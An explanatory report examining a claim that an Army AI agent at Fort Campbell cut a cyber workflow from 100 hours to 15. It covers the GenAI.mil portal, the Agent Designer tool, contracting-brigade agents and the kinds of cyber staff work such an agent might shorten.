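# The Army AI agent reported to cut a 101st Airborne cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15

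## What was said about the 101st Airborne's agent, and by whom

In November 2026 the lead of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, which helps military units use generative AI, said that an AI agent had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. A workflow is a repeated series of steps that runs from the first input to an approved product. Soldiers at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, the home of the 101st Airborne Division, helped build the agent.

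That short statement is the only public record of the claim. No public source gives the speaker's name, the exact date, the occasion or the name of the task. "Cyber" is a broad term in an Army division, and could cover either the paperwork for connecting a computer to a network or the hunt for an intruder on it. The model behind the agent, the number of soldiers who helped and the jobs they held are also unpublished. The agent may have been in daily use by November, or it may have run once in a trial. The public record also doesn't show who timed the work, or whether the hours are one person's labour, a whole team's labour or elapsed time.

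The speaker also had a stake in the figure, because the task force exists to spread tools of this kind and a saving of 85 hours helps justify its work. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is a reason to want the timing records behind it.

### AI agents and chatbots

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly. A chatbot lets a user type messages to such a model and read its replies. The Army has a chatbot for its recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, which *AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting* (Dietz, 2026) describes as a source of policy and regulatory guidance. Recruiters ask it questions and then decide what to do next.

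An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in several steps, using instructions, documents and sometimes other software. In the fuller kind of agent, ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model the task, the instructions and a list of available actions, such as searching a folder or querying a database. The model outputs either a request for one of these actions or a finished answer. If it outputs a request, the software carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a finished answer or reaches a limit the builders set.

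Compiling a monthly list of soldiers whose required courses have lapsed is a routine staff job unrelated to the Fort Campbell agent, but it shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. With a chatbot, a sergeant pastes in the roster, asks which entries are out of date, opens the regulation to check an exception, pastes that in too, and asks for a memo. An agent could fetch the roster, look up the regulation, compare the two and draft the memo. This would spare the sergeant the fetching and pasting between steps, which may be most of the work in a long workflow. But the sergeant would also no longer see each intermediate result, so if the agent misread a column at the start, the error could reach the memo unnoticed.

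The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, distinguishes agents from models somewhat differently. It says an agent first determines whether its model's training is sufficient for the request and, if not, prompts itself to get more information, for instance from data sources outside that training. This describes the retrieval step fairly but overstates an agent's ability to judge when retrieval is needed, because language models are often poor judges of what they know and can answer wrongly with full confidence. Builders who need a current or local fact therefore do better to require the lookup in the agent's instructions than to leave the decision to the model.

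People use the word "agent" loosely. It can mean anything from a chatbot with saved instructions and a few attached documents to a program that works through dozens of steps and makes changes in other systems. It is unknown where the Fort Campbell agent falls in that range. This matters for the claim because an agent that drafts a document for a soldier to check saves time in a different way from one that queries the network and fills in the forms itself.

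### The division at Fort Campbell

The 101st is an infantry division that specializes in air assault, which means carrying troops and their equipment into a fight by helicopter. The "Airborne" in its name dates from when it was a parachute division. In an exercise described in a U.S. Army photo report from May 2025, helicopters moved a brigade's worth of combat power more than 500 miles, from Fort Campbell to Fort Johnson in Louisiana.

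The 101st also gets new equipment and methods early. Col. Richard Ryan Bell of its 3rd Mobile Brigade said in a U.S. Army media roundtable that three years earlier the Army had selected the division as its lead experimental unit for air assault and strategic mobility. All three of the division's infantry brigades have since converted to the mobile brigade combat team, a newer Army design for light infantry. Photographs from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) show soldiers from the division readying a small drone for a live-fire exercise at Fort Campbell in March 2026. A team seeking soldiers willing to try an AI agent would have found a unit used to experimenting, so results from the 101st may not carry over easily to units with less practice at it.

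The division had been using language models for staff work before November. Bell told Breaking Defense (2026) that when the division issued an operations order, which tells subordinate units what to do, his brigade used AI to send out its own warning order in under half an hour. A warning order gives the units below early notice so they can start preparing. Bell said the help with analysis and drafting left more time for war gaming, in which a staff tests its plan against the enemy's likely moves. He added that a brigade in a defence typically publishes its orders at about the time the enemy's reconnaissance arrives, which leaves its battalions little time to prepare. With AI tools, he said, the battalions had their orders done 72 hours ahead.

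Bell's account concerns planning and has no known link to the cyber agent, but it is a useful comparison because it includes detail that the November statement lacks. Bell identified the task and its start and end points, from receiving the division's order to issuing the brigade's warning order. He did not say, at least for the half hour, how long the same job took before. The Fort Campbell claim includes times before and after, but there is no public description of the job. Bell's figures are also a commander's recollection of his own unit's performance, so neither account is a measured trial.

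### GenAI.mil

The task force takes its name from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial generative AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened it in December 2025 as a secure platform for every member of the department. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reports that several Pentagon employees got a pop-up inviting them to use the tool, and that some wondered whether it was part of a cybersecurity test. They learned it was genuine from posters around the building and an email from Hegseth.

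When the portal opened, it offered a specialised version of Google's AI tool, according to Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education. The following month, according to the same account, Hegseth ordered each service secretary and component head to send a catalogue of current data holdings to the department's chief digital and artificial intelligence office within 30 days. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," he said. Such orders bear directly on agents, because an agent for a cyber task would be of little use without access to the relevant documents and databases.

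DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that GenAI.mil had a mixed early reception, but by then the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force had all adopted it as their preferred platform of its kind. A senior member of the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate told DefenseScoop that defence officials had recently used the portal to create 100,000 agents. That total is more plausible if most of the agents are simple, since staff can easily build simple agents in plain language with Agent Designer, a Google tool on the portal. The total also covers all agents created, so it gives little indication of how many are still used. The task force's name suggests that the Fort Campbell agent came from the same portal, though nothing public confirms this. If it did, the November statement highlights one success from a very large number of agents.

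For about its first eight months, the portal's main model was Google's Gemini. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported in early July that more models were on the way, and on August 31 the Pentagon announced two of them, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) called the integration long-anticipated. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that personnel may use the portal's military edition, ChatGPT Mil, for work involving controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified government information that staff may handle only under set rules. Details of how a unit's network is arranged and protected can fall into that category, so a cyber agent would probably need at least this level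 of permission.

By November, a team building an agent on the portal had at least three families of model to choose from. Models differ in speed, in how reliably they follow long instructions, and in how often they invent details. The choice of model also affects whether anyone could repeat the result, because an agent built on Gemini in the summer and moved to ChatGPT in the autumn might need different instructions and make different mistakes.

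Use of the portal grew quickly through 2026. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported 1.5 million Pentagon users in June, and Kelley reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July. The newest count comes from Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, published on September 24. The June and July figures could include everyone who had ever signed in, while Graham's covers a single week. If so, use grew more than the figures suggest, because the total who had ever signed in by September would be higher than Graham's count.

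The number of users doesn't measure time saved, since someone who asks Gemini to tidy one email counts the same as a staff officer who runs an agent all day. Claims about what the tools achieve have come mostly from the officials who promote them. In June, when Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, was among those encouraging staff to use the portal, officials were boasting of using AI to generate reports for Congress, according to Hale's title. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told Kelley it was "a really exciting time for generative AI in the department." The November statement is another positive claim from senior officials, but it is unusual in giving two numbers for one piece of work.

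### The task force and its leaders

The GenAI.mil Task Force (GenTF to the department, the GenAI Task Force to others) dates from May 2026. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reported that the chief digital and AI office, which was also to receive the data catalogues, had announced the task force. It is meant to speed up the use of generative AI by placing technical experts in operational units, where they help fit the tools to soldiers' existing work. That arrangement should produce agents built with soldiers on their own bases.

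Two captains, Anthony McHugh of the Air Force and Ryan Hetrick of the Army, led the GenAI.mil task force at the start, though captain is a fairly junior rank for a department-wide post. Hetrick had been future operations and AI lead for the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of U.S. Cyber Command that works against foreign hackers. Executive Gov's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* says he had also led AI integration at Cyber Command for a year and a half. With that background, he would have known where to look for slow cyber work in an Army division.

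By July the team was already streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, Collins wrote in the same profile. The corps is the headquarters above both the 82nd and the 101st, so Fort Campbell was a natural place for the team to work next, but no public source gives the date that work began there. The task force was founded at most about six months before the November statement. If it started the agent itself, the soldiers and experts had to choose the task, build the tool and see a result in that time, so the 15-hour figure can be based on only a short period of use.

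Hetrick's background suggests that he was the November speaker, but the public statement identifies the speaker only as the lead. The task force had two leaders in the spring, and its leadership may have changed by November.

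## How agents are built on GenAI.mil

Users usually build agents on GenAI.mil with Agent Designer, Google's plain-language builder. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google introduced it on the portal on March 10, 2026, for unclassified work.

It is not publicly known whether the Fort Campbell team used it, and other options were available by November. ChatGPT Mil includes custom GPTs, which are saved versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use it for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms. A team with a programmer could also have written its own software and connected it to the portal's models, or worked on a different military system.

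### From a description to a working agent

Google's public instructions describe the commercial edition of Agent Designer, and the portal's version may differ in some details. The builder first types what the agent is for. Google Cloud advises against requests as bare as "Create an agent for sales emails" and recommends specifying where the information comes from, what the output should look like and what to leave out. The builder can also tell the tool to ask questions first, which helps because people who have done a job for years tend to skip what seems obvious to them. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing from the Defense Standardization Program Office, reports that the portal's version has a guided question-and-answer session of this kind, as well as a manual route.

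Suppose a staff officer wants help with after-action reports, which record what went well and badly in an exercise. The officer's description might tell the agent to read the observers' notes, group them by phase of the exercise, draft a report in the unit's format and list separately any points on which two observers disagree. Gemini uses this description to write a first version of the agent, which is mainly a set of instructions in ordinary prose. One person can make an agent in an afternoon because nobody has to retrain the model. The software gives the model the same instructions every time the agent runs, so a badly worded line will cause the same trouble on every run until someone fixes it.

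Our officer would probably next attach the report template, the relevant regulation and a good report from last year. When the agent runs, the software searches these documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. Retrieval makes the model more likely to use the right passage, but the model can still misread it or fill a gap from its training. The search can also miss a passage, such as an exception in an annex that uses different words from the question. Olness's briefing therefore overstates the effect when it describes retrieval as restricting the model to answers from the uploaded text. The same briefing tells users to check the citations against the original document, which is sound advice because the restriction is incomplete.

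For a simple job, the agent is now nearly finished. For a longer one, the builder can open a diagram of the workflow and split the job among subagents coordinated by a main agent. In the after-action example, one subagent could sort the notes, another could write the draft and a third could compare the draft with the template. Google Cloud's *Agent Designer* recommends this arrangement for complex tasks that break down into smaller steps, and a single agent for well-defined tasks. Splitting the job keeps each set of instructions short and makes it easier to find the step that went wrong. It also takes more runs of the model, and an early mistake can still carry through to the draft.

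The builder tries the agent in a preview window and adjusts its instructions. Google suggests starting with a basic version and testing again at each stage. But testing two or three easy cases tells the builder little about how the agent will handle hard ones. A better test would be to run the agent on notes from several past exercises, including a messy one, and compare its drafts with the reports the staff approved. Google's procedure doesn't require such a test before the builder clicks "Create."

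The builder can also set the agent to run on a schedule and can share it. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promised that staff could share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment." In practice, sharing was more awkward, at least at first. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who works for the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, wrote in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* that he had to add colleagues one at a time. He had no link to send them, and they had to know where in the menu to look.

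### What an agent can read and reach

Agent Designer is authorized at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's cloud security rating for sensitive unclassified data, so staff may give an agent controlled unclassified information (CUI). According to Olness, they may not enter classified data, personally identifiable information or health information. This constrains Army staff work, much of which involves lists of named people. The roster of soldiers with overdue courses, for instance, would probably count as personal information, so a builder would have to remove the names or use another system.

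The ban on classified data matters more for a cyber agent. If the Fort Campbell agent runs on the portal's unclassified version, any classified part of the job must happen elsewhere. In September, Pentagon official James Mazol said the department was going to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

Accounts differ on what an agent can connect to. Google's commercial edition can link to Gmail, Google Drive and the project-tracking tool Jira. Schaeffer found the portal's version much more isolated. His agent wrote a brief every morning on personnel recovery news but couldn't email it to him or his team. It could use only public sources and files he uploaded, and it couldn't reach email or SharePoint, the Microsoft system where many offices keep their documents. The portal also couldn't produce a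 downloadable spreadsheet, so users had to copy the text and build one by hand. He concluded that Agent Designer was largely a way to make customized chatbots.

Olness's briefing, dated August 5, is more favorable. It describes agents that connect directly to the War Data Platform, the department's central store of logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data. Each agent has the same access as its user, so a clerk who can't open a financial dataset can't reach it through the agent either. The platform may have improved after Schaeffer wrote. But the briefing labels its main example of such an agent "visionary," and its final slide reproduces the prompt used to start making the briefing with an AI tool. The briefing is decent evidence that the connection existed by August, but weaker evidence that ordinary units were using it.

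The difference greatly affects how much work an agent can take over. If it reads only what people upload, someone still has to collect the files, start the agent, and move the result to wherever it needs to go. That may be little extra work in a workflow that is mostly reading and writing, but if the workflow consists mainly of pulling records from several systems, people would still do most of the work.

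### How many agents, and how many in use

By mid-April, less than five weeks after Agent Designer's release, staff had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one use of one agent by one person. The most popular uses included drafting after-action reports and staff estimates of what an operation would require.

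The agents average about 11 sessions each, but this is a very poor guide to a typical agent because use can be extremely uneven. Breaking Defense notes that a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions a week while a niche one may run only once. The average would still be about 11 if 1,000 of the agents had 1,000 sessions each and the other 102,000 shared the remaining 100,000, or about one apiece. Nobody has published the figures that would show how use is distributed, such as how many agents had more than one user, or how many ran at all in their second month.

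The official's other figure suggests that many agents were little used. In mid-April there were about 180,000 sessions a week, below the average since launch of more than 220,000 (1.1 million sessions in under five weeks), even though the number of agents had kept growing. That was fewer than two sessions a week per agent. Use of new software often drops after an initial burst of curiosity, and the drop doesn't mean that the agents still in use were poor.

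Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page that Google sponsored, gives a later total of more than half a million custom agents since the launch. Over 40,000 of them appeared in the first week, when the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had expected a handful. Google sells the tool and has an incentive to publicize a large number, but the figure is plausible given the pace in April. There is no matching session count, so the total can't show whether regular use grew at a similar rate.

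User counts don't measure agent use, because they cover the whole portal, including people who only use it to chat. They are also inconsistent. Mazol said in September that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. That same month, Graham reported more than 1.7 million users in a single week, so Mazol may have been repeating an older figure.

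By then the Pentagon was looking at how to change the way it integrates agents and maps their workflows, Stanley said at the conference where Mazol spoke. He wanted models of the right size for each job because he was worried about computing capacity. That worry is understandable with half a million agents, some of them presumably near-copies of one another.

### Three agents in a contracting brigade

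One of the better-documented Army examples comes from the 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, which arranges contracts for other units, including III Armored Corps. *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes three agents that went live across the brigade on April 8, only 29 days after Agent Designer reached the portal. One helps produce market research reports, another helps draft performance work statements, and the third reviews those statements. Rodriguez doesn't name the tool used to build them, but his mention of their "instruction fields" is consistent with Agent Designer.

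All three deal with paperwork that comes before a contract is awarded. Suppose a unit wants a company to maintain its generators. Somebody first has to find out which companies do this work, on what terms, and whether small businesses could compete for it. The answers go into the market research report, which helps the contracting staff decide how to buy the service. Then somebody writes the performance work statement, which tells the contractor what results to achieve. It might require a broken generator to be running again within two days and explain how the Army will check. A vague statement causes trouble for years because the Army can't easily hold a company to a standard it didn't write down.

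The brigade has published neither its instructions nor any sample output, but the documents suggest how the agents divide the work. The research agent would organize what staff have found about suppliers into the brigade's report format. The drafting agent would turn the unit's description of its needs into a statement with the required sections. The review agent would check a finished draft against the rules and the template, and flag anything missing or unclear. All three jobs take in text and produce text, following a known format and written rules. None strictly needs a live connection to another system, so the limits that Schaeffer ran into would matter relatively little here.

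Separating review from drafting is sensible because an agent that only checks a finished document against a checklist has a narrower job than one that must write and check at the same time. Staff can also run the review agent on statements that people wrote. If the same model does both jobs, though, the review isn't an independent check, because the model may misinterpret a clause when drafting and again when reviewing.

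Both the contract specialists and the units that need the goods or services have the agents. Giving the units access may be the most useful part of the arrangement. A generator mechanic who writes one work statement every few years will probably leave things out, and the specialist will send it back. If the mechanic's unit can run the review agent first, it might avoid some of those exchanges. Rodriguez reports that the agents produce documents faster and improve their quality and compliance, but he gives no hours, error rates or number of contracts, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

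The brigade can also share its instruction fields with other offices in the Army Contracting Command, which then adapt them to their own templates. The 905th Contracting Battalion is doing something similar. Sharing a tool this way is easy because it only requires sending a few pages of text, but each office ends up with its own copy. If the 418th later finds a mistake in its instructions, or a regulation changes, the other offices have to update their copies themselves.

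### Placing experts in a unit

The 418th's agents are for routine paperwork that its own staff know well. Other jobs are harder to hand to an agent because no one has both done the work and learned what the software can do. The GenAI.mil Task Force's placements are meant to combine the two kinds of knowledge, though the Pentagon has only outlined the method.

A good expert would start by watching the soldiers work, because written procedures tend to leave out informal steps, such as a phone call to find out which of two spreadsheets is current. An agent built from the written procedure alone will fail at those steps. The expert and the unit then have to choose a task. A good one comes up often, takes a lot of reading or drafting, and has a finished product that an experienced person can judge quickly. Next they build a rough version, let the soldiers try it on real work, and fix what goes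 wrong. Before the expert leaves, someone in the unit needs to learn how to change the agent and take responsibility for it.

The task force's first reported placements were at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Collins cites a Pentagon LinkedIn post that said members joined the two headquarters "to reduce workflows from days to minutes." His account doesn't identify any of the workflows, and the quoted phrase could equally describe the purpose of the visit or its result. This makes it even weaker evidence than the Fort Campbell claim.

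U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, has described the same general method in much more detail. When the war with Iran began in February, the command's leaders moved data scientists and engineers onto the floor of the operations centre. They had previously worked in a different building and received requests by email. On the floor, they could watch events on the same screens as the operators, who brought problems straight to them. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, asked for a usable first version of each tool within 24 hours, followed by feedback and repeated revision. Samuelson said the team made roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

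The specialists built one tool for the command's political adviser, who was getting hundreds of pages of State Department cables and had to find the few that affected the command's work, for instance because a country was restricting flights through its airspace. The tool collected the cables and summarized the relevant ones. Another tool gave the commander a morning summary of the past day's movements, including how many were late. Samuelson said this summary took about 15 seconds to produce, while a team of probably four or five people had once needed hours. The 15 seconds covers only the final step, and the data about aircraft and cargo must already be in the system.

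Transportation Command's experience supports the idea that sitting next to the users speeds up building, but it is not a test of the task force. The experts were the command's own analysts, and they worked in Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many streams of military data, including classified intelligence. This gave them far more data to connect to than a builder would have in Agent Designer. They also stayed at the command after the initial rush to build, whereas the task force's experts are visitors. Some of the wartime prototypes remain in use, though Samuelson didn't say how many. A high rate of abandonment would be acceptable for tools that took a day to make.

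### When the builder leaves

A unit may not need outside experts. In the 82nd Airborne, the 319th Intelligence and Electronic Warfare Battalion has used its own tools since October 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. Warrant Officer Charles Davis, the battalion's chief maintenance officer, built them in Maven Smart System, which he had never used before that year. "No one told me I couldn't, so I started making tools," he said in DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*. The tools combine information on people, equipment and property into a live picture of how ready the battalion is to deploy, which matters because the division must be able to leave for anywhere in the world within 18 hours. Davis already knew which figures the commanders kept asking for, so he could skip the watching stage.

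The Army briefly took VECTOR, a tool another soldier built to help troops prepare for promotion boards, offline for a compliance review. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said such reviews were standard for new tools and defended VECTOR as the kind of initiative he wanted. He also said his office's biggest challenge was the Army's size, and in particular catching duplicated work.

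Soldiers change posts every few years, and an enthusiast like Davis may be the only person in the unit who understands what he built, so the tool may be left with no one to maintain it. The Army is training many more such people. In a 48-hour elective at its Command and General Staff College this spring, 130 officers built agents for the units they were about to join, though nearly two thirds had little or no experience of using AI in operational work. Hauck (2026), in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, describes one of them, Maj. Andrew Fletcher, who took his agent with him to the 96th Civil Affairs Battalion. If he leaves in a few years, the battalion may have to use the agent without him, or may lose it as well.

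An agent built in Agent Designer is easier to hand over than conventional software because its instructions are in English, which a successor can read. The successor would also need the attached documents, access to the agent and a set of old cases with known good answers. Those cases matter most when the underlying model changes, as it did when the portal moved to newer versions of Gemini within its first months. The successor would need to rerun them to know whether the agent still worked as well.

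If the regulation in an agent's files goes out of date and no one replaces it, the agent will keep producing fluent, correctly formatted drafts based on the old rules. A new arrival who never did the job by hand would have trouble noticing. Since soldiers at Fort Campbell helped build their agent, someone on the base probably understands how it works. The Army hasn't said who maintains it or whether the task force handed it over.

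## Cyber work in an Army division and the steps an agent can shorten

No public source names the workflow behind the Fort Campbell claim, so the best available guide is the ordinary work of a division's cyber staff. Three of their jobs involve enough reading and writing to fill 100 hours: reviewing vulnerability scans, writing the security documents a system needs before it may run, and sorting through network logs. The agent may shorten one of these jobs or do something else.

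### Who does the work and why it takes so long

A division takes its own network into the field, including laptops, servers, data radios and satellite terminals. Its signal staff, the G-6, runs and secures this network. A separate cell plans cyber operations alongside electromagnetic warfare, such as jamming enemy radios. The U.S. Army field manual *Cyberspace Operations and Electromagnetic Warfare* also covers the two together. The cyber cell's plans are often classified, so an agent on the unclassified side of GenAI.mil is more likely to help the G-6.

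The division is part of a much larger structure. The U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.71* (2019), a manual on network operations, covers organizations from theatre-level signal brigades down to single bases, corps and divisions. An order to fix a software flaw can pass through several headquarters before it reaches a sergeant, who then has to find out which of the unit's machines have the software. In a memo, the U.S. Army (2025) requires the owners of some systems to have processes for receiving such orders and reporting compliance. They must also exchange information on the system's security with their cybersecurity service provider, the organization that helps monitor and defend it. Each of these duties adds a record that someone must keep up to date.

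Several people may also handle the same problem. Another 2025 U.S. Army memo, on qualifications for cyber jobs, lists vulnerability analysts, security managers, control assessors and authorizing officials as separate roles. Suppose an analyst finds that a server accepts weak passwords. The security manager records the weakness and arranges a fix, the assessor tests the fix, and the authorizing official, who usually sits outside the division, decides whether the server may keep running with any weakness that remains. Separating the roles keeps people from approving their own work, but someone has to write up the same weakness again for each reader, a kind of rewriting that language models are good at.

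Field equipment adds to the workload because it can be switched off for weeks between exercises. When soldiers turn it on again, it may need dozens of updates at once, often just before the unit has to leave.

### Reviewing vulnerability scans

A vulnerability scanner is a program that checks the machines on a network for known flaws, such as an out-of-date web browser. It lists each flaw on its own line, with the machine's address, the flaw's severity and a suggested fix. If a division has 2,000 machines with an average of 15 flaws each, the list has 30,000 lines. The staff also need the orders that set deadlines for fixes, last month's list of unfinished work, and an inventory showing who owns each machine.

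Most of the work that follows is matching and drafting. Staff remove duplicates, find each machine's owner, look up the deadline for each flaw and check whether it was on last month's list. Then they write instructions for each unit and update the tracker. An agent can do nearly all of this, but its language model shouldn't do every part, because a model reading thousands of lines can skip some or miscopy an address. A well-built agent would use a short conventional program to match identical serial numbers exactly, and use the model only for entries that don't match, for instance to identify "supply laptop, front desk" and "LOG-LT-017" as probably the same machine.

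A better inventory would shorten the job even without an agent. FedTech (2025) reported that the Army was automating its software bill of materials, a detailed list of the components in its software. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, staff can use the list to look up which programs contain it.

Deciding what to do about a serious flaw is harder to hand over to an agent. Suppose the server that holds the division's maps needs an urgent fix, but installing it means a restart in the middle of an exercise. A model can list the options, but someone with authority has to weigh an hour without maps against the chance of an attack. An agent that only reads uploaded files also can't install the fix or scan again to confirm that it worked, because both steps require access to the live network. The process produces an approved list of fixes and exceptions, followed by scan results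 that show which fixes worked.

The most dangerous mistake an agent could make here is to treat missing data as evidence that machines are secure. If 40 laptops were off during the scan, the file lists no flaws for them, and the agent could wrongly count all 40 as secure. It could also mark a fix as complete because a unit emailed that it had "pushed the patch," even though nobody had rescanned the machines. The builder can prevent much of this by having the agent compare the scan with the full inventory and accept only a new scan as proof of a fix.

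### Writing security documents

Before an Army system may connect to a network, an authorizing official has to approve it. For years the Pentagon has handled this through the Risk Management Framework, a process for choosing security measures, testing them and accepting the remaining risk. In September 2025 it announced a successor meant to rely more on automation. The Department of Defense's *DTM-20-164* (2020) lists separate written instructions for the framework and for managing vulnerabilities. Written rules like these help an agent's builder because they give the agent a definite standard to check a document against.

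The official receives a package that typically includes a diagram of the system, an inventory, test results and a plan for fixing known weaknesses. In the longest part, the writer explains how the system meets each required security measure, or control. For example, one control might require the system to lock an account after several failed logins. The writer then has to describe how the system does that and attach evidence, such as a copy of the setting. If a system had 300 controls and each took 20 minutes to write up, this part alone would take 100 hours.

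An agent could read the manuals, configuration files and previous package, find the passages relevant to each control and draft all 300 entries. It could also catch inconsistencies, such as a diagram that shows 12 servers when the inventory lists 11. The contracting agents at Fort Hood that Rodriguez described do very similar work.

People still have to find out what the system actually does. Someone may need to enter a wrong password several times to see whether the account locks. The assessor then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the authorizing official has to accept or refuse the risk.

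An agent doing this job is prone to describing the system as the rules require it to be, rather than as it is. If the rule says that accounts must lock after three failed logins, the draft may state that they do, with no setting to support it. That sentence will look like the correct ones around it, and a reviewer who has read 200 of them may approve it. The instructions should therefore require the agent to cite specific evidence for every entry and to leave the entry blank if there is none. Last year's package is also a risky source, since the system may have changed.

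Of the three jobs, this one seems to best fit the drop from 100 hours to 15, because it has a clear beginning and end and mostly involves turning one set of documents into another. FedTech also reported that the Army Cyber Technology and Innovation Center had done its latest security update to CamoGPT, one of the Army's own AI platforms, in hours instead of months. But automated testing or a simpler approval process can produce savings like that without a language model.

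### Sorting through network logs

Computers and network devices keep logs of events such as logins, connections and programs starting. For systems covered by the 2025 memo on service providers, the provider and the owner set logging standards according to how critical the system is. A busy server can record millions of events a day, and an intruder's activity may appear in only a few of them.

Conventional software already collects the logs and raises alerts. Suppose a soldier's account logs in from Kentucky at 9:00 and from another continent at 9:10. An analyst gathers the related records, checks whether the soldier was using a service that hides a computer's location, perhaps phones the soldier, and then closes the alert or passes it up with a written report. A model can write the search commands, group alerts that have the same cause, summarize the records and draft the report.

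The agent would need a live connection to the logs, because uploading millions of lines by hand every morning would be impractical. It would also need local knowledge that may not be written down, such as that a contractor tests the backup system on Tuesdays. Without that knowledge, it may treat harmless activity as an attack. It may also invent a harmless explanation for a real attack. Cutting a suspicious machine off the network is a judgement about military risk as well as a technical step, since the unit may use that machine to order ammunition.

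*Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser for Army intelligence, as saying that AI could speed up research and data queries but that automated analysis in the intelligence community "doesn't exist today." He was talking about intelligence, where analysts often have to guess at an enemy's intentions, so his remark shouldn't be taken as a limit on what current models can do with logs. A capable model with good access could investigate many routine alerts from start to finish. In a division, access and local knowledge are probably bigger obstacles than the model's ability.

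The Fort Campbell figure is also harder to apply to log work because that work is continuous. The saving would have to refer to a defined piece of it, such as one investigation or one month's report.

### The 179th Cyber Protection Team's use of Gemini

The Army has described one case of cyber soldiers using a language model for planning. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, February 2026) reports that the 179th tried Gemini during an exercise. A Cyber Protection Team helps defend important networks and searches them for intruders. The 179th trained to protect systems for deployment planning, aviation, logistics and medical care. A division leaving Fort Campbell in a hurry would depend on the same kinds of systems.

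The soldiers used AI tools, including Gemini, to break down complicated planning problems, organize large amounts of technical and operational data, and speed up their risk management and mission defence plans. A mission defence plan identifies the computers a unit needs for its task and how to protect them. If helicopters have to leave by 6:00, for example, the plan might prioritize the server that schedules their fuel and include steps for the crew to follow if it fails.

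Hull doesn't describe the prompts or the drafts, but it is fairly clear where a model would help with such a plan. The soldiers could give it the commander's priorities and a list of systems, and ask it to make a table showing which systems support each task, then turn the table into a draft in the standard format. The model couldn't identify an old computer that the fuel schedule also relies on but that is missing from the list. Someone would have to ask the people who run the airfield or examine the network.

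Soldiers reviewed and validated every AI-assisted output. That is a sensible rule, but it catches errors more easily than omissions. A reviewer can check a server's name in the draft against the records, but nothing in the draft will show that a server was left out. To notice that, the reviewer needs to know the network well or make an independent list.

Hull's article appeared a month before Agent Designer reached GenAI.mil, so the team was probably using Gemini as a chatbot. The article supports the claim that a language model can help with cyber planning, but it doesn't support any particular time saving, because Hull doesn't say how many hours the plans took with or without Gemini. He is also an Army officer writing for Army Cyber Command, and he mentions no mistakes in the drafts.

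### AI on the Gabriel Nimbus data platform

Army Cyber Command has also added AI to Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's platform for very large sets of cyber data, which the command uses to defend networks, monitor users' activity and hunt for attackers. Garrett (2026), in *Speed as a Weapon*, reported in June that the platform collected data well but that analysts struggled to make sense of so much data quickly enough. The AI tools are NimbusAI, which runs workflows on the data, and GuardianGPT, which lets people ask questions in ordinary language.

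In most tools of this type, the model turns a question into a database query, the database runs it, and the model summarizes the results. An analyst might ask which machines contacted a suspicious address last night. Writing that query by hand takes training and some trial and error, so the tool could save a skilled analyst several minutes and let a new one ask questions they couldn't yet write queries for.

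The weak point is the query. Many logs record events in Coordinated Universal Time, which is five or six hours ahead of Fort Campbell. If the query doesn't account for the difference, it will search the wrong part of the night and may find nothing. The resulting answer, "No machines contacted this address," would look the same as one from a correct search. If the tool displays the query next to the answer, an analyst who can read the query has a chance of spotting the error.

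Capt. Ryan Brown, who leads integration of the platform, told Garrett that NimbusAI "empowers one analyst to act as many." He said it would let soldiers spend their time assessing threats the system had already identified. His description makes a time saving plausible but doesn't show how large it would be. The Army hasn't published times from before and after the change, or the number of real intrusions analysts found with and without NimbusAI.

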